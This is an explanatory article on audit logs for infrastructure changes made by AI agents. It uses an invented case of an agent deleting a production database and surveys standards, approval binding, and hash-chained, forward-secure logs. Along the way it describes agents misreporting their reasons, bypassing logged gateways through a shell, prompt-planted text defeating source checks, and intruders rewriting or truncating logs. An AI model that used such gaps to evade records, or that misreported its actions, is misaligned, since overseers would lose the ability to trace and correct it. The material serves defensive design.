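# Audit logs for infrastructure changes made by AI agents

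## How an AI agent changes infrastructure, and where records are made

An audit log is a record that lets someone later establish what happened in a computer system, who or what did it, on whose authority and with what result. NIST's *audit log*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as "a chronological record of system activities". Another entry, NIST's *audit trail*, adds that the record should let a reader reconstruct a sequence of events from inception to result. Each entry in the log is called an audit record.

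Companies have long kept audit logs of changes to their infrastructure (the servers, databases, networks and access permissions that their software depends on). Until recently, administrators made these changes by typing commands or through scripts they had written. AI agents now make them too. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and acts by calling tools. A tool call is one request to use a tool, such as a cloud command, with its arguments.

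### One deletion, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a retailer asks an agent to cut the company's storage bill. The agent lists the company's volumes (virtual disks), finds a large one with no server attached, and deletes it. That volume held the order database, and an administrator had detached it the evening before for maintenance. This example is invented, but agents have deleted real production data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns its customers about a very similar case, in which an agent studies storage costs, wrongly concludes that production data is unused, and deletes it to save money.

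The engineer's instruction goes first to the harness, the software that runs the model, executes its tool calls and usually writes the record of the run. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) counts all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next as part of the harness. This code assembles the prompt, extracts tool calls from the model's output, runs them and returns the results. The model produces only text, so when it writes a tool call such as "delete volume 7", nothing happens to the volume until the harness runs the call.

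Before the harness runs the call, it may have to ask a policy decision point, the service that decides whether to allow it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) insist on separating the model, which proposes an action, from the system around it, which must still establish who is asking, decide whether to allow the action, and enforce that decision. If the retailer's rule lets the agent delete any volume with no server attached, the policy decision point approves the call.

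The call needs a credential, the key or temporary token that the cloud provider accepts as proof of identity. If the agent runs on a developer's laptop, the credential comes from the developer's settings. If it runs on a hosting service, the operator configures a role, a named set of permissions, for it. The call may also pass through a gateway that translates tool calls into cloud commands. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

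The last component is the control plane, the interface through which people and programs create, change and delete infrastructure. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes it from the data plane, where a service does its daily work. Launching a server is a control-plane action, while reading from or writing to a volume is a data-plane action. The control plane confirms that the credential has permission to delete volumes, then deletes the order database.

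### What each point can write down

Every stop on this path is a possible place for a record, and every one of those records lacks something.

| Point on the path | Record it can supply | What that record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction (chat or ticket) | The engineer's name, words and time of asking | The actions that followed |
| Model | Text explaining the choice, if the harness keeps it | Any guarantee that the explanation is true |
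| Harness | Prompt, tool call, arguments, reply | Changes made by other routes; often the approval and the time |
| Policy decision point | Proposed call, matching rule, verdict | Whether the call then ran; calls that bypassed the check |
| Credential issuer | Role, recipient, time of issue | What the holder did with the credential |
| Control plane | Credential, command, parameters, time, response | The instruction and the reason |
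| Volume | Reads and writes while it exists | Who ordered its deletion, and why |

The control plane's record is the most solid of these and shows the problem most clearly. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents* lists the fields in CloudTrail, the provider's log of calls to its services, including the identity behind the request, the time, the action, the network address, the client software, the parameters and, for actions that change something, the response. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes the identity in more detail, including its type, the credentials it used and, for temporary credentials, how the caller obtained them. The list has no field for the reason behind a request, and the provider could hardly record one, since it never received the instruction "cut the storage bill". Someone who reads only this log can see that a certain role deleted volume 7 at 02:14, but can't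 tell whether an agent made a bad inference or an engineer ordered the deletion.

The harness has the instruction and the model's stated reasoning, so its record could complement other records, but it has two problems. First, the model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so Shah and Kathrotia want harness code to write each record to a store that the agent cannot modify. Second, existing harnesses leave out basic facts. Shah and Kathrotia describe a replay of existing agent logs, which rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. They also cite a benchmark of logs from failed multi-agent runs, on which the best of three early methods found the step responsible in 14.2% of cases. That figure reflects weak methods as well as weak logs, but it suggests that a saved transcript may not be enough to explain a failure.

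A gateway sits between the two. For its own MCP server, AWS records the tool call's exact parameters, the caller, a session identifier, the result and the running time. The session identifier groups the deletion with the agent's other calls. The conversation stays in the harness, and matching it to the gateway's log takes some care because the log omits a prefix that the agent's side shows in tool names, and the log files do not list calls in order.

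Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to block an action. A control near the model has rich context about the task but little power to enforce anything, while one near the resource has strong enforcement power but little context, often only the identity of the credential holder. Records involve a similar trade-off. An investigator of the lost database needs the harness's records to learn the purpose of the deletion and the control plane's records to confirm that it happened. The provider also keeps its own record of the same actions outside the harness, so a bug in the harness does not compromise both records.

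### Audit logs, debugging logs and monitoring

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats audit as producing evidence for auditors, regulators and incident responders, and rejects the idea that adding a label to the logs most software already produces turns them into an audit log. A debugging log helps a programmer find out why a program misbehaved. The programmer chooses what to record, often reduces the detail once the program works, and freely deletes old files. Performance monitoring measures how a system is running, in response times, error rates and disk use, and losing one measurement in a thousand barely changes the average.

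The rules for handling monitoring data reflect that tolerance. *OTLP Specification 1.4.0*, OpenTelemetry's widely used standard for sending such data, separates server errors that allow a retry from those that do not. When a retry is not allowed, the sender must drop the data and should keep a count of what it dropped. This makes sense for monitoring data, because a malformed measurement would fail on every retry and clog the queue. Applied to the retailer's deletion, the same rule could leave a count of one dropped record and no record of which volume was deleted. An audit log may be sent through the same system as monitoring data, but somebody has to decide what happens to records that the server rejects.

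### Integrity, completeness and coverage

People often call a log "reliable" without saying in which respect, and a log can be excellent in one and poor in another.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries since the system wrote them. If an intruder edits the record of the deletion to name the engineer's role instead of the agent's, the log has lost its integrity. An append-only log protects against this by letting writers add entries while ensuring that nobody can change or remove one unnoticed. Such logs commonly use a hash chain, in which each record carries a fingerprint of the one before.

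Completeness means that every event that should have an entry has one. If the harness sends the deletion command and crashes before writing the entry, the log keeps its integrity, because every entry is exactly as the harness wrote it, but it has no record of the deletion. Cloud providers' logs can have the same problem. CloudTrail's format has a field for late or corrected records, and AWS says one possible reason for them is an outage that kept a service from logging its events, which it calls exceptionally rare.

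Coverage is the share of actions that pass through a point where something records them. If the agent makes ten changes, eight through the gateway and two by typing commands into a shell, the gateway's coverage is 80%. Even if the gateway records all eight correctly, it has no record of the other two. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge this limit in their own design. Their signed, hash-chained logs expose tampering and deletion, but an attacker who steers the agent onto an unlogged side channel remains an open problem.

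Ordinary configuration can leave gaps in log coverage even without an attacker. AWS marks calls that come through the MCP servers it manages, so that customers can tell agent activity from human activity. However, an agent with a shell can run the equivalent command directly under the developer's existing credentials, and that call is not marked. A rule that forbids deletions through the managed server does not block the shell command either. AWS also classes calls made through the managed server as "data events", which are logged only if the customer turns on logging for them. If that logging is off, deletions made through the managed server may go unrecorded, while those made through the shell are logged as the developer's.

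When a system cannot make the check or the record, a fail-closed design refuses the action and a fail-open design lets it proceed. If the retailer's log store is down at 02:14, a fail-closed harness leaves volume 7 alone until the store returns, while a fail-open harness deletes it with no log entry. Tallam builds the fail-closed rule into the architecture, so that no action proceeds unless every applicable control approves it, and traces the idea to "fail-safe defaults", a classic design principle of computer security. A system can also fail closed on the check but open on the record, refusing every action that its policy decision point has not approved but still acting when the log is full.

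### What is different about an agent

Administrators delete the wrong volume too, and scripts have done so at scale. An agent differs from a person most obviously in speed. AWS notes that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, so a logging outage too short for anyone to notice could hide many changes. A script can be just as fast, but unlike an agent, it follows steps its author fixed in advance, so an auditor who finds a gap in the log can read the code and work out what the script must have done.

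That fallback isn't available with an agent. The agent's code shows which tools are available, as AWS points out, but not which ones the model will call or what it will use them on. That choice depends on the instruction, what the agent happened to read, and the model's reasoning at the time. Running the retailer's agent again might produce a list of unused volumes without deleting any. If nobody recorded the inputs to the original choice, they probably can't be recovered.

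Shared credentials make it harder to tell whether an agent was involved. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 43% said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% said they let agents operate under human identities, and 68% said they could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the answers are self-reported and a company that sells identity management for agents paid for the survey and helped write the questions. It is still easy to believe that agents share credentials with people, since using the developer's credentials takes the least effort.

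The agent also acts on delegated authority. The engineer asked for a smaller bill and never mentioned volume 7. A larger system might pass that authority through several agents, with one planning the savings, another inspecting the disks and a third issuing commands. Tallam argues that existing authorization software reduces such a chain to one member, typically the most recent caller. Surapani and colleagues call the result an attribution gap, in which a call carries a valid credential but nobody can trace it to a task that a human authorized. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate.

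Surapani and colleagues cite another sponsored survey as evidence of how common the gap is. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected 285 responses in September and October 2025, and only 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace agent actions across all their environments. Surapani and colleagues present this as tracing to a human sponsor, but the survey's wording was "a human or system", so the share that can trace actions to a person may be lower.

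The retailer must therefore decide three things before it lets an agent manage its volumes. The first is what to record, so that the engineer's request, the agent's choice, the approval and the deletion can be linked afterwards. The second is how to protect that record from people who would alter it and from failures that would prevent an entry from being written. The third is whether the agent may delete anything while the retailer cannot be sure of a complete record.

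## What standards and laws say a record must contain

No finished standard specifies what to record when an AI agent changes infrastructure. The retailer that lost its order database can draw on a general US catalogue from 2020, a European law whose logging requirements have not yet taken effect, two standards that were still awaiting final approval in September 2026, and a few internet drafts. These documents all cover basics such as time and identity, but their coverage of the exact command, the approval for it, and what it destroyed is much weaker.

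### The general baseline from NIST

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of safeguards, which NIST calls controls. US federal agencies must apply it, and many other organisations adopt it voluntarily. The latest release, from August 2025, did not change what an audit record must contain.

NIST's control AU-3 requires each record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people, processes or objects involved. The cloud provider's entry for volume 7 meets all six requirements, so the retailer could fully comply with AU-3 and still not know whether an agent or an engineer deleted its database.

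Two related provisions narrow that gap. An extension, AU-3(1), lets the organisation add fields of its choice. NIST's examples include the access rules the system applied and the individual identities behind a group account. The second example fits agents well, since many share accounts with people. Control AU-2, which covers which events to log, requires the organisation to explain why the events it chose are adequate for investigating incidents afterwards. A retailer that lets agents delete storage volumes would struggle to explain this if its log didn't show whether an agent or an employee made each change.

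AU-2 also refers to NIST's change management controls. CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change need control, review each proposal for its effect on security and privacy, document the decision, and keep records of the changes. CM-5 restricts who may make changes, and its extension CM-5(1) requires the organisation to enforce those restrictions automatically and keep an audit record of each enforcement action. AU-3 requires only an entry about the deletion, but the change controls also require a proposal and a documented decision before it.

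They suit changes that people propose in a ticket and review over days. Nobody can review thousands of calls a minute that way, so an organisation with busy agents will usually approve whole classes of change in advance. The retailer's rule about unattached volumes is an approval of this kind. The rule then takes the place of the individual decision, and a record of the deletion needs the version of the rule that was in force at 02:14. (What to do when logging itself fails is the subject of a separate control, AU-5.)

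### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its logging duties cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. For most of these systems, the article does not specify which fields the log must contain, but it requires the log to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, track the system after its sale, and monitor its operation in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the period of each use and the people who verified a match.

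Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, objects that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. If the retailer tells its customers that a person approves every deletion, a log that satisfies Article 12 may still be useless for checking that claim.

Articles 19 and 26(6) set out how long logs must be kept. Article 19 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and Article 26(6) applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use could be both provider and deployer. The duty covers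 logs that the AI system generates, so it may not cover the cloud provider's independent record of the same deletion, although an investigator might well prefer that record.

None of these duties apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and in August 2027 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. According to Zhao, they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

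Most infrastructure agents will probably never fall under these articles. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Its closest entry to cloud administration covers AI systems meant as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Large cloud and data-centre operators can count as critical digital infrastructure, but "safety component" is a narrow term. The Act's recitals give fire alarm control systems in cloud computing centres as an example, and they exclude components used only for cybersecurity. An agent that controls fire suppression in a data centre could qualify, but one that cleans up a retailer's disks is very unlikely to.

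An agent that is not itself high-risk may still administer the servers behind a high-risk hiring system. The hiring system's log has to help identify substantial modifications, and the agent may be making them. The agent's changes would then arguably belong in that log.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 and the European standard prEN 18229-1, both on logging for AI systems, should eventually supply the technical detail. According to Zhao, the ISO text reached stage 50.20, the final ballot, on 28 August 2026, and the European text was "Under Approval" at the end of September. The European standard could matter more in law, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity once the European Commission has published the standard's reference. Zhao could not read either text, so it is unclear how well they deal with agents.

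### Internet drafts written for agents

The most specific proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and drafts expire after six months. A "must" in a draft binds only people who choose to implement that draft.

One of them has some institutional backing. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), started as an individual draft by authors from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads has since adopted it under the name AIMS, for AI Identity Management System. In the July version, Kasselman and colleagues require durable, tamper-evident audit logs whose events record at least seven things:

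- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system for which the agent acts, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time, with an identifier for matching the request to other logs
- any assessment of the agent's condition or risk that influenced the decision
- any later correction or withdrawal of access, and its cause

Zhao points out that this minimum, which the adopted text keeps, requires the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. The omission may do little harm for a deletion if the retailer names volume 7 as the resource. It would matter far more if the agent changed a firewall. The log could meet the minimum by recording the firewall as the resource and "add rule" as the action, without showing whether the rule admitted one office computer or the whole internet. Some commands also have a dry-run option,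 which tests the caller's permission and changes nothing, so a single argument can determine whether a database is deleted.

The list also lacks the result of the action. A decision to allow the deletion of volume 7 doesn't show that the deletion happened.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a much more detailed format, but it has less standing because it is an individual draft from a security company, CyberSecAI, that no IETF group has adopted. Its newest revision, dated 19 August 2026, has twelve mandatory fields. Four identify the record, the agent, the session and the preceding record. The other eight are the agent's version, the time, the action's type, details and outcome, a trust level that reflects how well others can verify the agent's identity, a fingerprint of the preceding record, and the phase.

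The best idea in the new revision is the phase, which shows whether an entry was written before, during or after the action. An entry written only afterwards cannot prove that a check came first. For systems that are high-risk under Annex III, Sharif therefore wants one entry before every change to external state and another after it. However, the outcome "success" has two meanings. In an entry written after the action, it means that the action completed, but in one written before, it means only that the policy let the action proceed. Someone who counts successful deletions without checking the phase could include some that never ran.

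The format has some surprising gaps for an infrastructure log. Recording the model's identity is optional. The format has no field for the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and it records a human only after they intervene in an action. It stores tool arguments only as a hash, a fingerprint computed from the text. In Sharif's worked example, an agent pays someone £500, and the log doesn't show the payee's name in readable form.

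An investigator can still use a hash to test guesses, though this is a roundabout method. To learn which volume was deleted, the retailer could hash the deletion command for each of its volumes and see which result matches, but only if somebody kept an inventory from before the deletion.

Sharif's summary of the law also contains errors. It still gives August 2026 as the starting date, places the six-month minimum in Article 12, and presents the list for biometric systems as a general requirement. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, but both concern logging.

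Other work at the IETF is at an earlier stage. An individual draft on audit architecture argues that auditing agents requires links between intent, delegation, authorization and execution, which existing mechanisms often fail to provide. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposal for a discussion session, lists a data model for records as required work, which suggests that people working on the problem don't think a common format exists yet.

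### Why an approval must name the exact arguments

Suppose the retailer, after its loss, requires an engineer to confirm every deletion. The agent asks in its chat window whether it may delete the unused volume. The engineer, thinking of volume 9, clicks yes, and the agent deletes volume 7. The log now contains an approval and a deletion a few seconds apart, and nothing in it shows that they concern different volumes.

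Zhao works through a similar problem at an invented firm whose agent sends email. The firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant before the agent sends any attachment outside the company, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. For one email, the authorization server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. Both entries listed the same recipient and fingerprint, and the agent's log named the grant. The three records were written separately and agree, so this email met the policy.

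For another email, the agent's log recorded only a click in its own chat interface, and the authorization server's complete log had no matching grant. That email broke the policy, even though the agent's log attributed the click to a user's account. Zhao cautions that this doesn't show that the user wanted the email stopped, and that a valid grant wouldn't show that the user understood it.

Kasselman and colleagues also say that clicks "do not by themselves constitute authorization". They want the agent to turn a confirmation into a formal grant from the authorization server. They acknowledge that a way to do this may still need to be designed for confirmations that become necessary mid-task, which is presumably the usual case with agents.

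A safer procedure for the retailer would start with the complete command: delete volume 7, in this region, with the dry-run option off. The policy decision point shows the command to the engineer and stores its fingerprint with the approval. Just before execution, the gateway computes the fingerprint again and refuses the call if the two differ. An individual IETF draft on authorization evidence defines two linked records for this comparison. The first is signed and commits to the exact bytes of the approved request before the agent sends it. The second commits to the recorded fingerprint of the request that was sent.

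Matching arguments are not enough. An agent could use the same approval twice, so Shah and Kathrotia include the approval's identifier and the number of times the agent has used it. Conditions can also change between approval and execution. If an administrator reattached volume 7 after the engineer's approval, the command would still match exactly but would now delete a disk in use. The approval therefore needs to expire quickly, and the system should check again that the volume is unattached immediately before deleting it.

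Even a careful design can easily get the link between an action and its approval wrong. In Sharif's payment example, the payment record points back to an approval record that gives only the policy and the amount. The approval record doesn't include the payee or a fingerprint of the payment's parameters, so a £500 payment to anyone could point to the same approval.

Zhao accepts the objection that people who must approve every command soon stop reading them, and suggests approving batches, with one grant that lists several items. The engineer could, for example, approve the deletion of volumes 3, 7 and 9 together. The retailer's existing rule lets the agent delete anything unattached, whereas a batch grant shows the engineer the list before the agent acts and gives them some chance of recognising the order database. For large cleanups a rule may be the only practical option, but the record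 should then include a plain statement that no person approved the particular deletion.

### One complete record

The table combines these requirements in one record for the deletion of volume 7 under the retailer's original rule. Its values are invented, and it omits the fingerprints and signatures that protect an entry against alteration.

| Field | Entry | Question that nobody can answer without it |
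|---|---|---|
| Time and position | 02:14:07 UTC, step 14 of run 5512 | What happened just before and just after? |
| Human principal | Engineer E-204, storage team | Who asked for this work? |
| Agent and model | Cost agent 2.4; exact model version; tool definitions, version 31 | Which other runs could have the same fault? |
| Credential | Identifier of a temporary key for the storage role, issued to run 5512 | Which key should the retailer revoke, and what else did its holder do? |
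| Instruction | "Cut the storage bill", with a link to the full prompt | Did anyone ask for a deletion? |
| Exact arguments | Delete volume; volume 7; region; dry run off | What precisely did the agent request? |
| Policy version | Storage rules, version 12 | Did the rules allow this at the time? |
| Approval | Decision 6630, automatic, for these arguments only, used once; no human approver | Did the approval cover this command or another one? |
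| State before | 2 TB; unattached since 18:40; last write 18:39; no backup copy | What did the retailer lose, and did the volume look unused? |
| Outcome | Control plane accepted the request | Did the command run, fail or time out? |
| State after | Volume missing from the inventory at 02:14:40 | Did the deletion take effect? |
| Stated reason | "No server attached, so unused" | What explanation did the model give? |
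| Links | Ticket, gateway session, approval and control-plane request numbers | Do the entries in different logs describe the same deletion? |
| Writer | Harness, with verdict and reply copied from other systems | Who had the chance to leave something out? |

The state before the change may be the most valuable line in the record, but none of the standards and drafts above clearly requires it. NIST lists the system's condition after an event as one possible part of the outcome, but does not mention its condition before. Here the earlier state explains the accident. Someone had written to the volume at 18:39 and detached it a minute later, so it had been idle for less than eight hours when the agent called it unused. The harness can get this state with one extra query before the deletion. The entry only describes the volume, so recovering the orders would still take a backup.

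The record should contain the engineer's instruction in its original words. Harnesses condense long conversations to save space, and Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which condensing kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If the engineer had added "leave the database team's disks alone" and the harness later dropped that sentence, the record needs to include both the original instruction and the shortened text the model received. Without both, a reviewer could wrongly blame the engineer for leaving out the constraint or the agent for disobeying an order it no longer had.

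The policy entry must refer to a rule that software enforces. Many teams write security rules in the agent's instruction file. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84–96% of the rules in such files had no matching control in the harness. A record that cites "never delete production data" from such a file shows only that the model may have read the sentence.

The term "human principal" can also obscure a longer chain of parties. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the user who makes the request, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool itself. The user and the operator can disagree, for example when an engineer requests something that company policy forbids. If several agents took part, the record should list them in order, with the authority each received.

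The agent and model entry must include more than the model's name. Before accepting that a deployed agent is the one its operator documented, Zhao would check the model, the matching version of its tool definitions, and the version of each control around it, such as the approval step. Changing a tool description can alter the agent's choices even when the model stays the same.

No component has all this information at 02:14:07. The harness can record everything up to and including the approval and the prior state before it sends the command, then add a second entry with the outcome. If it crashes in between, an investigator will at least know from the first entry to check whether volume 7 still exists. The verdict and the control plane's reply are copies, so the investigator should compare them with the originals in the other two logs.

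The link numbers make that comparison possible. In Zhao's example, a third email has no identifier to match it with other logs, and the authorization server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. Zhao classes the email as undecidable because it may have been approved even though the records contain no approval. The retailer can reduce this risk with little effort by issuing a fresh credential for each run and putting the run number in the credential's session name, which the cloud provider's log will record.

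### Refused attempts and stated reasons

The log should also include changes that the agent attempted but could not make. Suppose the agent asked to delete volume 4, which still had a server attached, and the policy decision point refused. The infrastructure is unchanged. If the refusal came before the call reached the cloud provider, the control plane also has no record of the attempt, so the policy decision point or the harness must write one.

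If the log omits refused requests, the retailer can't tell whether the agent avoids harmful changes or is only being blocked from making them. For example, a log might show that the agent has never deleted an attached volume in a year. If it never tried, the retailer could perhaps relax the rule against such deletions, but if it tried forty times, the rule has prevented forty accidents. Logging refusals also helps the retailer spot workarounds, such as when the gateway refuses a deletion and someone runs the same deletion from a shell a minute later.

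The documents support recording refused actions to different degrees. NIST lists failed access attempts among the events to consider logging, and the AIMS minimum includes the authorization decision, whether the action was allowed or refused. Sharif is the most precise and defines a separate outcome for refused actions, with codes for reasons such as a missing permission or an out-of-date request. The log must record a refusal before execution, since a refusal recorded only afterwards is no evidence that anything stopped the action.

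The record should include the model's stated reason as something the model wrote, but an investigator shouldn't take it as the cause of the deletion. Sharif's format has fields for a fingerprint of the reasoning, a confidence score and a count of the alternatives the agent considered. In the payment example, the confidence score is 0.97. A fingerprint can show that nobody has changed the reasoning text since the fingerprint was made, but neither it nor a score the agent gives itself can show that the text describes how the model arrived at its choice.

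A stated reason is still worth keeping because other entries can contradict it. The agent called volume 7 unused. If the list of volumes it received showed when volume 7 was detached, the agent drew a bad conclusion from the relevant fact. If the list omitted that time, the retailer should fix the tool first. The record must identify what the model received to distinguish these cases, so Shah and Kathrotia want it to include the source and fingerprint of every piece of text that enters the model's context.

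The recorded source of a result can't come from the text itself. In one cited study, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it solved the problem.

### Secrets and personal data

Infrastructure commands often contain secrets. A command that creates a database may include the administrator's password, and a new server's start-up script may include access keys. Prompts can also contain customer records that the agent has read. A log that copies commands and prompts in full collects all of this sensitive data in one place, and an audit log usually has many readers and is kept for a long time.

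NIST warns that audit records can reveal personal information, especially when they include inputs, and its extension AU-3(3) limits such information to elements the organisation has identified in a privacy risk assessment. For credentials, Kasselman and colleagues repeat existing security advice to log a token's identifier or hash, never the token itself. Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit record and requires organisations that need the originals to keep them in a separate system with its own access controls.

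Hashing everything makes an investigator's work much harder and protects the data less than it seems to. Sharif says that nobody can reverse a hash, but when there are only a few plausible originals, anyone can hash each one and compare. Someone with a staff list could identify an employee this way, just as someone with an inventory could identify volume 7. Shah and Kathrotia use keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, so outsiders can't test guesses without the key. They keep text that reviewers need, including tool arguments, in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

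For infrastructure changes, a mixed approach seems best. The values that determine a command's effect, such as volume numbers, regions, ports and permissions, are rarely private, so the audit record can show them in plain text. If an argument is secret, the record can give its name and version instead, such as "order database password, version 5". Prompts and stated reasons can go into the restricted store, with a link from the main record. If that store deletes its contents sooner than the main log, the record of volume 7 will keep the command but lose the engineer's full instructions.

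People may also have a legal right to have their data erased, which is hard to reconcile with a log that nobody is supposed to change. Sharif proposes replacing the original entry with a tombstone, an entry that records when and why the content was deleted. The next entry still contains the original's fingerprint, which doesn't match the tombstone, so the tombstone stores the old fingerprint and verification software accepts the mismatch. Anyone who can write tombstones can therefore destroy evidence and call it a privacy request, so the retailer should not give that permission to the team that runs the agent.

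## How append-only logs expose alteration, and what they miss

Suppose the harness wrote a full record of the deletion of volume 7. An intruder might want to alter that record, or an employee might want to change the name in it. Anyone with write permission can change an ordinary log file in a text editor. Most append-only logs can't prevent the edit either, and how well they expose it depends on how much of the system the person making it controls.

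### The hash chain

The fingerprints in a hash chain come from a hash function such as SHA-256. A single changed letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Each fingerprint covers both the record and the fingerprint before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the i-th record, `h_i` is its fingerprint, `H` is the hash function, and `||` means joining two texts end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value, `h_0`. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a policy decision point for agents whose log uses this formula. The software writes each record in one fixed format before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would give a different fingerprint.

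The table shows a chain of four records from the retailer's log. The fingerprints are invented and only four characters long (real SHA-256 fingerprints have 64).

| Record | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after an edit to record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent lists the volumes | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. Agent requests deletion of volume 7 | c41e | 19d7 |
| 3. Control plane accepts the request | 70b2 | 5b08 |
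| 4. Agent reports the saving to the engineer | e85d | 2ac6 |

An intruder changes "agent" to "engineer E-204" in record 2. A verifier, meaning anyone who checks the log, starts from `h_0` and recalculates each fingerprint in turn. Record 1 matches, but record 2 now gives 19d7 instead of the stored c41e. If the intruder replaces that stored value too, the mismatch moves to record 3, because the harness calculated record 3's fingerprint from c41e. Replacing record 3's fingerprint moves the mismatch to record 4. Removing record 2 also causes a mismatch, because record 3's fingerprint wasn't calculated from record 1's.

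The intruder can avoid detection by rewriting everything from record 2 onwards. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can replace the second column with the third, and the altered chain will verify. This takes seconds on a laptop, even for a million records. A bare hash chain therefore only exposes changes made by someone who can't rewrite the later records or doesn't know that the chain is there.

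Adding a secret key helps somewhat. *HMAC-chained audit log*, the manual for bernstein, a program that coordinates agents, describes a chain built with a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without the key. The key file sits outside the log's directory, and bernstein won't start if other users of the machine can read it. An intruder who can only write to the log directory therefore can't recalculate the hashes to hide a change. But bernstein has to read the key, so anyone who takes over its account can read it too, as can an agent whose shell runs under that account.

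### Deleting the newest records

Deleting records from the end of a log is easier than editing one. An intruder who removes records 3 and 4 has nothing to recalculate, because records 1 and 2 still have their correct fingerprints. The shortened chain therefore passes verification, even if it is keyed.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), call this a truncation attack. They consider it realistic because the newest entries show the break-in, so an intruder will want to remove them. In the retailer's case, removing records 2 to 4 would leave a log in which the agent listed some volumes and stopped. A crash can shorten a chain in the same way, and in Shaw's experiments the shortened chains still verified.

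### Keys that change after every record

A fixed key has the further problem that stealing it once lets the thief rewrite the whole history. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this with a key that changes after every record. The machine that writes the log shares a starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each record, the logging machine then does three things:

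1. It adds the record to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to calculate a tag (a keyed fingerprint) over the new chain value.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, then erases the current key.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine after record 4, when it holds key 5 and has erased keys 1 to 4. To forge a tag for record 2, the intruder needs key 2, which can't be worked out from key 5 because the hash function can't be run backwards. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recalculate every key and check every tag. A scheme in which a stolen key doesn't compromise earlier records is said to have forward security. Schneier and Kelsey also derive encryption keys from the same sequence, so the intruder can't read the old records either.

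The scheme depends on no copy of the old keys surviving. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, note that secure erasure is hard to achieve. On a cloud server, an old snapshot or backup might well contain a key that the harness has since erased.

Schneier and Kelsey note that no method can protect records written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. They add that cryptography cannot prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires write-once media such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. Their scheme is useful only if the machine lacks a constant, reliable connection to somewhere safer, since otherwise it could send each record there.

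Truncation can still go undetected. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to detect missing records at the next contact, but Ma and Tsudik point out that it can't do so without an expected record count. An intruder who deletes records 3 and 4 can't write a new record 3, because key 3 no longer exists, but they can leave the log ending at record 2. It then looks like the log of a machine that had only two events to record. The intruder can also crash the machine on purpose, and Blass and Noubir (2017) show in *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* that the log then looks the same as it would after a real power failure.

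Ma and Tsudik also found a weakness in one way of checking such a log. Schneier and Kelsey let a reader ask the trusted machine to check only the last tag, on the grounds that it covers the whole chain. An intruder with key 5 can rewrite records 2 to 4, leave their old tags in place, and add a record 5 with a valid tag over the rewritten history. The last tag then passes, and the change is found only if the machine checks every tag.

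Ma and Tsudik's remedy for truncation is to keep one running tag for the whole log. After each record, the machine hashes the old running tag together with the new record's tag, then erases both inputs. To drop records 3 and 4, an intruder would need the running tag from after record 2, which no longer exists. A special closing record shows that a log ended normally. But nobody can verify one record without processing the whole log. An intruder with an old backup that includes its running tag could also restore it, and it would still verify. Ma and Tsudik also tested three public-key versions, but Hartung (2017) later broke two of them in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*.

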